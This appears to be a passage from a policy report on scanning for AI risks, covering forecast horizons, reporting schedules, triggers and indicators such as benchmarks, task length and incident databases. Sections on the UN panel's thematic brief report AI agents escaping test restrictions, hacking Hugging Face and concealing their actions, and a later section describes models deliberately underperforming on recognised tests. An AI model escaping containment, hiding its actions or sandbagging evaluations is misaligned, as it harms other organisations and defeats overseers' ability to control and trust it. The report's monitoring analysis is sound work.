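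The answers also contained a weak signal. Of the people who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six wrote that AI agents could be among the most surprising or significant influences on AI risk by 2025. Only 16% of respondents were very concerned about autonomous actions, so this group was probably about ten people. An average of 348 ratings can't show that a few respondents named a specific mechanism, so a scanner looking for weak signals would have read those comments first.

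Comparing the same people's answers about different periods is a better way to study the effect of the time window. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks report 2026* (2026) covers 2026, the period to 2028 and the period to 2036. It ranks adverse outcomes of AI 30th in the shorter term and fifth over ten years. An official who saw only the shorter-term list would hardly think about AI, while one who saw the ten-year list would put it near the top. The difference doesn't show that the ten-year view is right.

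In the MIT study, experts looked about five years ahead, and Saeri and colleagues found that AI systems with dangerous capabilities were among the risks with the most severe expected harms. This fits the same pattern, but different experts answered a different question more than a year after the Pulse Check, and any of these differences could explain the result.

The UN office looked further ahead for AI's benefits than for its risks. In August 2024, it asked 121 people about benefits over the next three years, and by what date they thought a major benefit was as likely as not. A similar question would have suited the risk survey, because respondents who expected trouble in 2026 could have said so.

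### One year and five years

A more recent UN exercise, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), looks at where science and technology will affect the UN's work over both the next 12 months and the next five years. It draws on answers from 192 scientists and technologists.

The five-year window is two years longer than the hypothetical legislator needs. The one-year window would suit a UN agency deciding whether to renew a contract for an AI system. The Board covers all of science, but AI features prominently. Its main findings include that AI is shifting from separate tools to systems that whole institutions depend on, and that gaps in governance are the dominant source of risk.

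The Board uses two windows but doesn't tie any of its four key messages to either, which loses some of the advantage of having two. An official who reads that regulation is lagging behind technology can't tell whether she has a year or five to respond. The Board fairly warns that the scan is "not predictive", but scanners can say when a response would have to start without claiming to know exactly when a harm will arrive.

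### What people can see further ahead

Looking beyond five years makes sense only if it reveals something that a shorter scan would miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides some evidence. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

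The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. Both groups thought that if such an event did happen, it had a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. About three-quarters of the risk they see before 2050 therefore falls after 2031, beyond the end of a five-year scan. Scanners in 2026 may not be able to say much about a particular accident in 2040, but they might identify decisions people are making now, such as connecting AI to power grids, that would make such an accident more likely.

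The forecasters also considered a far worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In a slow-progress scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid-progress scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

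These are much lower than the probabilities of catastrophe in the MIT study, but they are for a far deadlier event. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, whereas the MIT scale counted a million deaths as a catastrophe. Nobody can check either set of forecasts yet, and the 2100 figures mainly record what experts currently believe.

The cybercrime forecasts are more useful for choosing a time horizon because they cover several dates close together. The FBI reported losses of nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, a difference of $6 billion. That difference grew to $15 billion for 2028 and $24 billion for 2031. The speed of AI progress therefore matters little for a bank's plans for next year and much more for a government's plans for 2031.

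In *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the institute's earlier surveys, the average expert gives rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, but one reader argues that the summary misreports the experts' answers. A scan that looks five years ahead should probably consider both rapid and slow progress.

Events can also happen sooner than a cautious forecast suggests. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this because the company had already released the models, but the suspension would still have disrupted a firm that relied on them from abroad.

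### Ten years of conservation scans

The yearly conservation scan is the best test of looking further ahead, because it has run long enough for researchers to check its early topics. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used scientific papers and news stories to trace the 15 topics from the first scan. As described earlier, 11 of them had developed at least moderately after about a decade.

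They also asked 12 conservation organisations what they were working on. The proportion working on each topic had risen for nine topics and fallen for the other six, so users had lost interest in two-fifths of the topics even in a fairly successful scan.

The review can't show how long the window needed to be, because the reviewers checked the topics only once, after ten years. A topic that was important by 2019 could have become so in 2011 or 2018, and the difference would matter a great deal to someone who needs three years to respond. Organisers of an AI scan could easily check each item every year and record when it first caused harm.

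Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence, in ten years of scans, that participants' expertise explained which topics were chosen. This eases the worry that experts looking far ahead will simply predict a great future for their own speciality.

Accuracy isn't always the right measure of a scan, because people may act to prevent the risks it identifies. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports on what became of the issues from the 2016 scan. AI, which had been of marginal interest to conservationists, had become part of routine wildlife monitoring faster than expected. International agreements between governments had partly prevented unregulated fishing in the central Arctic. If only correct predictions counted, the fishing warning would be at least partly wrong, even though the danger was real. AI scans have the same problem, so their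 organisers should record whether anyone acted to prevent a risk before they count it as a false alarm.

### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

Critics object that focusing on distant AI risks diverts attention from people whom AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is reasonable, because a minister who has time for one meeting about AI and spends it on human extinction won't discuss the harm AI may be doing in the welfare office.

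Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary people's concerns. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant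 they would be.

People who had read about extinction mostly did not rate immediate harms lower than the control group did, which is evidence against the idea that distant risks crowd out present ones. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

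In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which was also consistent with chance. Existential headlines may therefore slightly reduce how serious people think present harms are, but the third experiment makes this less likely. Participants in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

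This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one thing means worrying less about another. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because the participants read a few headlines and answered questions straight away, and none of them had to divide a budget. A scanning team that has 1,000 hours a year and spends 300 on risks ten years away has 700 left for everything else, however worried it is about other risks.

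Because a scan's time is limited, as the critics say, the team should decide in advance how much to spend on each time horizon, but it should not exclude distant risks. The team will probably find more in its first 300 hours on the ten-year view than in another 300 on harms that courts, journalists and regulators are already following. Where nobody else is tracking those harms, as in many poor countries, the team should shift hours back to them.

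### Several windows in one scan

A scan of AI risks would serve more of its users if it covered two or three time windows instead of one. A company can act within weeks and needs detail about the next few months. That detail would be out of date long before a treaty took effect, so diplomats need a ten-year view, which is too vague for the company. Sensible windows might be up to 18 months, then up to five years, then up to ten. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the middle of the range, such as what current trends could do to particular parts of society in five to ten years.

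Time horizons vary widely in scans of other fields. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* covers developments in science over 5, 10 and 25 years. In an AI scan, five years would be the middle window, and a 25-year view would be mostly speculation.

Asking about extra time windows adds only a few minutes to a survey, but that could put off some busy experts. If the UN had asked about its 14 harms over three periods instead of one, each respondent would have had 28 more ratings to give, which would take less than five minutes at ten seconds each. The Scientific Advisory Board's whole survey takes only ten minutes, according to the Global Young Academy's call for participants, *SAB 2026 Horizon Survey*, so the extra ratings would make it nearly half as long again.

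Assessing issues over several time windows takes more work than assessing them over one. Suppose a team has 30 issues on its shortlist and needs two days to assess one issue for one window. Assessing them all would take 60 days of work for one window and 180 for three. The team can avoid most of the increase by spending half an hour per issue deciding which window it belongs in, about two days in total, and then assessing it only for that window.

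A small budget may be enough if experts volunteer their time. Sutherland and Ockendon put the total yearly budget of the conservation scan at £9,000, and they often spend less. That is about £360 for each of some 25 participants, which wouldn't pay for months of searching. A sponsor who can't rely on volunteers should expect to pay much more. Relying on volunteers also favours people whose employers let them take part.

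Several windows can also mislead busy readers, who may look at the first list and leave the rest for later. To prevent this, scanners can print beside each issue the date by which action has to start, which is the expected date of harm minus the lead time. If they expect a chatbot fault to cause harm in January 2028 and a company can fix it in two months, the company has to start by November 2027. If they expect another harm in January 2035 that only a treaty with an eight-year lead time could prevent, governments have to start by January 2027, ten months before the company, even though the harm is seven years further away.

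## Reporting interval: how often to scan and when to break the schedule

The deadline for starting action will change as new evidence comes in, so a sponsor also has to decide how often the scanners update their findings. This decision involves three separate rates, which people often treat as one.

Horizon scanning has separate intervals for collecting new material, assessing what it means, and reporting the results to readers. A team scanning for AI risks might run searches every night, meet once a month to assess what they found, and publish twice a year.

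Software can search overnight with little effort from staff, but assessing the results takes experts' time, and a report takes readers' time as well. A sponsor who asks for "monthly scanning" could mean 12 searches a year or 12 reports, which take much more work. A team that reports once a year should still collect evidence all year. If it searches only in the last month, it will find it harder to tell when a change began, and some of the evidence may no longer be online.

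### How quickly a report ages

Suppose an ability doubles every T months. Over an interval of I months between reports, it grows by a factor of

2^(I/T)

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 between one yearly report and the next. If AI systems could complete one-day tasks when the first report came out, they could complete tasks of about three to eight days by the second.

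A report is also somewhat out of date when it appears, because its authors have to stop adding evidence before they publish. If this delay is D months, the evidence is I + D months old just before the next report, and the factor becomes 2^((I + D)/T). The UN panel's chart of AI test scores ends in spring 2026 and the panel launched its report on 1 July, so D was about two months.

| Interval between reports | Growth over the interval | Growth with a two-month delay added |
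|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 to 8 times | 4 to 11 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times | 2.2 to 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| 1 month | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.7 times |

Shortening the reporting interval has diminishing returns. Moving from yearly to half-yearly reports cuts the worst case from 11 to 4. Moving from quarterly to monthly cuts it only from 2.4 to 1.7 and adds eight reports a year. Keeping quarterly reports but cutting the delay to two weeks would achieve most of the same improvement, reducing the worst case to 1.8.

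A sponsor can also use the formula to choose an interval. If she doesn't want task length to more than double before readers get new figures, the interval plus the delay (I + D) can be no longer than the doubling time (T). With a two-month delay, she needs a report every two to five months.

The calculation covers one measure of ability, and an eightfold increase in task length doesn't make AI eight times as dangerous. Other findings go out of date much more slowly. The UN panel reports that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, including the design of AI chips. That will probably still be roughly true in a year. It makes sense to update the fast-moving figures often and the rest in a yearly report.

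### The 45% score

One figure in the UN panel's July report was out of date by November. The panel reported that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on 9 November with the help of software tools.

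Most of the 29-percentage-point gap between the two scores has causes other than progress in the little more than four months between them. The panel took its figure from the leaderboard run by Scale AI, which helped to create the exam. That leaderboard excludes results achieved with tools, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

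Higher scores were also public before July. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the top score, 48.4%, as of 12 February. By May, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. If Anthropic's two models were tested under similar conditions, scores rose by only about 10 points between spring and November. The other 20 points of the gap already existed when the panel published, so more frequent reports would not have removed them. The panel could have avoided most of the problem by checking a second leaderboard and printing the date and test conditions beside the score.

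### What frequent reports cost

The Royal Society summary warns that very regular assessments may need significant resources to attract and keep the right people. If each of the UN panel's 40 members spent ten days on a report, one report a year would take 400 days of work and four would take 1,600, enough to occupy seven people full time.

Frequent deadlines also leave less time for checking and agreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in April 2026, less than three months before it launched its report. The Manushya Foundation, a nongovernmental organisation, complains that the report is "toothless" despite 386 references, 40 members and three months of drafting. Haste may have contributed, but the foundation puts more of the blame on the panel's lack of authority, and the UN General Assembly had told the panel not to prescribe policy. More time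 would not have changed either of those constraints. An extra month of checking might have caught the old exam score, but it would also have made the other evidence a month older.

The London workshop participants saw a tension between reaching legitimate international consensus and keeping up with AI. They also suggested that consensus building should include a range of views instead of only seeking agreement. That could save time, because members can record a disagreement faster than they can settle it.

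Readers have limited time too. If an official needs three hours to read each quarterly report and only one in four affects her work, she may stop opening them and miss one that does.

A shorter reporting interval helps more when the reader can respond quickly. If findings turn up at random times, each one waits half an interval on average before it appears in a report. An AI company that can fix a fault in two months would therefore take an average of eight months from the finding to the fix with yearly reports, but three and a half with quarterly ones. For a legislator who needs 36 months to respond, the same change would cut the average total from 42 months to 37 and a half, and for diplomats negotiating a treaty it would make little difference.

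A report may also need to arrive in time for a particular meeting. The UN panel presents one report a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, under the General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The first Dialogue was on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the United Nations held the press conference for the report the week before, which gave delegates five days to read it. Publishing a month earlier would probably have helped them more than a second report in December.

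### The UN panel's first thematic brief

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that prompts an extra report or review. Good triggers let a team keep a long interval between regular reports without delaying urgent news.

Urgent news came soon after the UN panel's July report. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. Laura Masaracchia writes in DataEthics that Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

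The first entry on the story in the OECD's public incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has the same date as OpenAI's confirmation. A second, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), followed a week later. According to the first, nobody lost customer data. The second added four more platforms and listed data theft among the consequences, without specifying whose data. A count of entries would have shown two incidents, and even someone who read both would have needed an expert to work out what had happened.

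The UN panel published its assessment on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's confirmation, in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Without the brief, governments would have had to wait for the panel's 2027 report. The panel used disclosures from both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety instructions and conceal what they do. More capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding their activity, so stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop later ones. The panel also found that no organisation or country sees enough incidents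 to spot every pattern, which is a good reason to pool reports internationally.

The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. That was sensible, because one incident can show that something is possible but gives almost no evidence of how often to expect it. The panel described options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but made no recommendations.

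It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates on the same page. This is a reasonable way to publish quickly, as long as the updates appear and readers can see what changed. The brief also came out during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders were in New York, so the calendar may have influenced the timing of even this extra report.

### Who can call for an extra report

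The UN panel had no trigger in the strict sense of a condition fixed in advance. The General Assembly lets it issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". This discretion makes it harder for a government to suppress a brief about one of its own companies or demand one about a rival's, but it also allows the panel to decline to cover an incident without explaining why.

A sponsor could set a firmer rule. For example, if an AI system broke into another organisation's computers and that organisation confirmed it, the panel would have two weeks to decide whether to write a brief, and would have to publish its reasons. A minority of members, perhaps eight of the 40, could have the right to require a brief.

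The condition can't be too loose. If a brief takes 40 days of expert time and the panel can spare 200 days a year, the panel can write five briefs a year. If 50 events a year met the condition, the panel would have to turn down 45 of them, and the condition would have done little to help it choose.

A trigger also works only if the scanning team hears about the event. The agents' activity had begun by the time the panel launched its July report, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had made it public. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Royal Society summary noted in 2024 that AI companies, unlike those in international aviation, don't have to share information to take part in their market. Hugging Face, an outside victim, reported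 the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its role. If a similar failure stayed inside one company, a scanning team without a disclosure agreement might never learn of it.

### When events set the agenda

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the UN panel took up this incident first and why it treated it as a problem of AI agents. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They argue that a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will predictably take harmful shortcuts, and that the companies' legal liability is reason enough to act.

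They are right to ask about the choice. In July, the panel named several possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work, but agents weren't among them. It had already linked chatbots' flattery of users to documented deaths, but it published a brief on a computer break-in first.

In its July report, the panel had already called AI agents a "governance step change" and described growing evidence that they violate instructions, so the incident seems mainly to have made agents a higher priority. The panel also acknowledged the ordinary security failures and discussed civil liability, although Tucker and colleagues think it focused far more on the models than on the companies.

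A panel that chooses its topics in response to events is more likely to overlook slow harms. In the earlier invented example, companion chatbots gave harmful replies to 900 children over a year, but nothing newsworthy happened on any single day. For such cases, a sponsor can set a trigger based on a running total, such as 100 confirmed harmful replies to minors within 12 months.

### Fixed, triggered and mixed schedules

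A fixed schedule works well for tracking effects on the SDGs, because official figures are slow to come out and readers want to compare years. It also works for regulation when the law sets a date, as with the yearly review of the EU's lists of banned and high-risk uses. Another benefit is that somebody has to look for problems even in a quiet year.

Triggers alone work for watching a known danger, such as a model becoming able to help novices make a pathogen, when the people responsible can respond within weeks. They work poorly for anticipating unfamiliar risks, because weak signals rarely activate them. The student's paper on bargaining agents, for example, wouldn't meet any condition a sponsor is likely to write. Readers also can't tell whether a long silence means nothing happened or nobody was looking.

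Most scans of AI risks need regular reports and a way to publish between them. The United Nations describes its AI panel's work this way, and the International AI Safety Report also has updates between editions. The UN panel can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. If it used both briefings to update its fastest-changing figures, and spaced them evenly between yearly reports, it would update those figures every four months. With a two-month delay, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 1.8 to 2.8 times before readers got a new figure, instead of 4 to 11 times with yearly reports alone.

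A team on a mixed schedule needs to keep some time free. If a team with 1,000 hours a year commits them all to the regular report, the first urgent incident will make that report late. It could instead reserve 200 hours for unscheduled work and, if nothing urgent has happened by October, use them to study a slow harm that no single event would have brought to its attention.

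## Indicators: what to measure and what a change in it means

Regular reports and triggers both depend on indicators. An indicator is something observable that a team tracks as evidence of a risk nobody can observe directly. For example, a competition authority can't measure the risk that AI agents will push up prices across an economy, but it can count the firms that let such agents bargain for them.

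### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator has a stated link to a risk, a known source, a threshold and a planned response. In the invented example of the bargaining agents, the authority could track the share of wholesale orders that AI agents place. This share is linked to the risk because agents can hold prices up together only if rival firms use them. The data come from quarterly returns by the 20 largest wholesalers. The threshold is 30% of orders in any one market. When a market passes it, a named analyst has six weeks to compare profit margins there with those in similar markets.

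If the team doesn't state how an indicator relates to what it is tracking, it might count research papers on AI agents, which could increase even if no wholesaler bought an agent. If the source of a figure isn't known, nobody can tell whether it rose because the market changed or because different firms answered. A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the data can always find a reason to wait. If nobody has to respond, a reading of 31% will be mentioned in the next report but lead to no other action.

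The threshold also has to allow for noise. If the share usually moves by three percentage points between quarters, chance alone will soon push it past a threshold set one point above today's level.

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator shows harm that has already happened. The agents' share of orders is a leading indicator. Wholesale margins are a lagging indicator because buyers are already paying too much by the time margins rise, and official SDG statistics lag by years.

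Earlier warnings are usually less reliable, because more has to happen before the harm follows. If harm requires three more steps, each with a 50% chance, an indicator that moves before all three will be followed by harm one time in eight, while one that moves just before the last step will be followed by harm half the time. Most teams need both leading and lagging indicators, since the lagging indicator shows whether the leading one predicted what followed. If agents' share of orders passes 30% in ten markets and margins rise in none of them, the authority should start to doubt the link between agents' share and margins.

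| Family | What it measures | When it moves | A common false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as computing power | What companies could build | Before a model exists | Nothing seems to change, although better methods are making models more capable |
| Capability tests | What a model can do under test conditions | Before or at release | Progress seems to stop because the test has run out of hard questions |
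| Task length | How long a task AI can complete, in human working time | Before or at release | An uncertain estimate looks exact |
| Adoption data | Who uses AI, and for what | After release, but before most of the harm | Trivial and serious uses count the same |
| Incident counts | Harm and near misses that somebody reported | Mostly after the harm | Harm seems to grow because reporting has grown |
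| Expert judgement | What informed people expect | At any time, even before there are data | Opinion seems to shift because different people answered |

### Computing power

Companies need chips and data centres before they can train a larger model, so computing power is one of the earliest indicators. The UN panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. A sharp rise in one country's share would suggest that its companies could soon train more capable models. These figures leave out clusters that their owners keep secret, and they don't show whether a cluster is used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

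Models can also become more capable while computing power stays flat. If a new method needs half as much computing for the same result, a company can do with its existing chips what used to take twice as many. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes two such developments. One is cheaper models that perform well, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other is the spread of "reasoning" models, which break a problem into parts. Reasoning models need less investment up front because they build on existing models, but they use more computing power for each answer. Someone who tracked only the largest training runs would underestimate both developments.

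### Capability tests and saturation

Developers and outside testers give AI models sets of questions or tasks, called benchmarks, and report the share each model gets right. A company that tests a model before release can learn about a dangerous ability before the public can use it.

Benchmarks quickly become too easy to measure further progress. According to the UN panel, the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of the questions correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95%.

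GPQA Diamond was a useful indicator while scores were low, because better models had plenty of room to score higher. Now, even if the next model is far better at science, it can score only about five points higher, and someone who looked only at the chart would think progress had stopped.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation more precisely. A benchmark is saturated when its top models score so alike that chance could explain the differences, and when they are also close to the highest score the test seems to allow. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best score and the fifth-best by the standard error of that gap (SE), and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

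R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The standard error is calculated as if a test with n questions had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate the results.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test with 400 questions. The standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points, R is 0.27 and S is 0.93, which is very high saturation. With 10,000 questions, the same scores give a standard error of about 3.4 points and an S of 0.70, on the border of high saturation.

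Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 were highly saturated. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. When they analysed many factors together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for number of questions is partly built into the formula, because the same two-point gap gives a lower saturation index on a larger test.

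They also found that keeping the questions private didn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Benchmarks prepared by experts lasted better than others of a similar age.

The index can also be high on a test that models mostly fail, for example when the five best models all score about 20%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. Faulty marking can also produce a plateau. They cite OpenAI's finding that the checks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed.

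If a test fairly samples a skill, saturation (a score near 100%) means that models have the skill, which may be what the scanners wanted to know. They should start using a harder test before scores get that high, so that they have results from both tests for the same models.

### Memorised answers and models that recognise tests

A test can overstate a model's ability if the answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 60 of them were on a website the developer used for training, along with their answers. A model that can solve half of such questions without having seen the answers gets all 60 right from memory and 70 of the other 140. It scores 65% instead of 50%, and a scanner might report the extra 15 points as progress.

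Comparing a model's results on public and private questions can reveal memorised answers, but a difference doesn't prove memorisation. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks made little difference to the 50% task lengths of most models but reduced that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. The reduction came from removing one group of tasks on which the model had scored highly, and those scores seemed legitimate to METR.

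Tests can understate ability as well. The UN panel warns that models that recognise a test of a dangerous ability might do worse on purpose, whether or not a person has told them to. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. A model that produces working instructions for making a pathogen has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked badly, or the model may have recognised the test.

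Researchers are trying to detect this by training a second program on a model's internal activity to judge whether its answers are honest. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access than they usually have. Without that access, scanners should treat a low score on a test of dangerous abilities as weak evidence of safety and look for signs of the same ability in data from real use.

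### Task length

A percentage on a test means little to most readers, so METR converts its results into human working time. METR times skilled people on each task, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% "time horizon" as the task duration at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

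The curve can take the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% task length, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the system has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task, 25% on a 24-hour task and 80% on a two-hour task. Its 80% task length is therefore only two hours. A reader who sees only the eight-hour figure may think the system can reliably do a day's work.

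The growth rate of task lengths is better established than the lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the task lengths by 28% to 47%. By contrast, METR found in its own check that noise in the human times may have inflated the best models' 50% task lengths, perhaps enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

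A scanner should therefore watch for a change in the doubling time rather than rely on a threshold such as "ten hours". But the doubling time could also be distorted if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

Estimates for the best models are also imprecise because METR had few very long tasks. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an enlarged set as nearly saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower one, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if task length doubles every four months.

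The doublings may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time people need. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of rapid doublings might only mean that models were moving through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

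METR has since broadened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

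Developers can improve a model by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming. An increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is therefore good evidence that it is getting better at such work. It is weaker evidence about how well AI can choose a research direction, or how a chatbot will treat a distressed teenager.

### Adoption data

A model can't do much harm until somebody uses it, so adoption data usually change before most of the damage occurs. Adoption can grow quickly; the UN panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A yearly survey could have missed that whole rise. The US Census Bureau publishes figures every two weeks on whether firms use AI to produce goods and services, and the FSB considers them among the most frequent available.

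Survey answers depend on what counts as using AI. A bank where one clerk writes emails with a chatbot and a bank where AI approves every loan may both say they use AI. If the survey only counts firms, it also gives a small local lender the same weight as a national bank.

Indirect measures are harder still to interpret. The FSB reports that AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks grew for much of the past decade and then levelled off for three years. The banks may have slowed their work on AI, or started buying AI instead of inventing it. British surveys fit the second explanation, since outside suppliers implemented 33% of the AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. But a scanner with only the patent figures could easily have reported that banks were losing interest in AI.

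### Incident counts

Incident databases mostly record harm after it happens, and the largest questions about them concern their sources. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor takes its cases from the news. The service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models also classify each article, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, the event takes that label.

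Under the OECD's definitions, an incident leads to actual harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, and a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. This partly answers a question in the Royal Society summary about whether near misses should count, because the OECD can record many of them as hazards.

The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, began with a more manual search. A research assistant chose search terms based on links that two researchers had gathered, then read the relevant results on the first three pages of Google. The database comes with a warning to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of everything that has gone wrong.

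A rise in either database's count may therefore reflect more reporting. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful incidents in one year and newspapers cover 5% of them, so the database records 50. The next year there are 1,100 incidents, but AI has become a popular subject and newspapers cover 10%, so the database records 110. The count has more than doubled, although the number of incidents has grown by only 10%. If editors later lose interest, the count could fall while incidents continue to increase.

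Changes in method can have the same effect. The OECD introduced its current system in November 2024 and is relabelling older cases to match. Its methodology page gives the average number of incidents and hazards a day as about 10 in one passage and 30 in another. Anyone who used the lower figure for one year and the higher for the next would report that harm had tripled.

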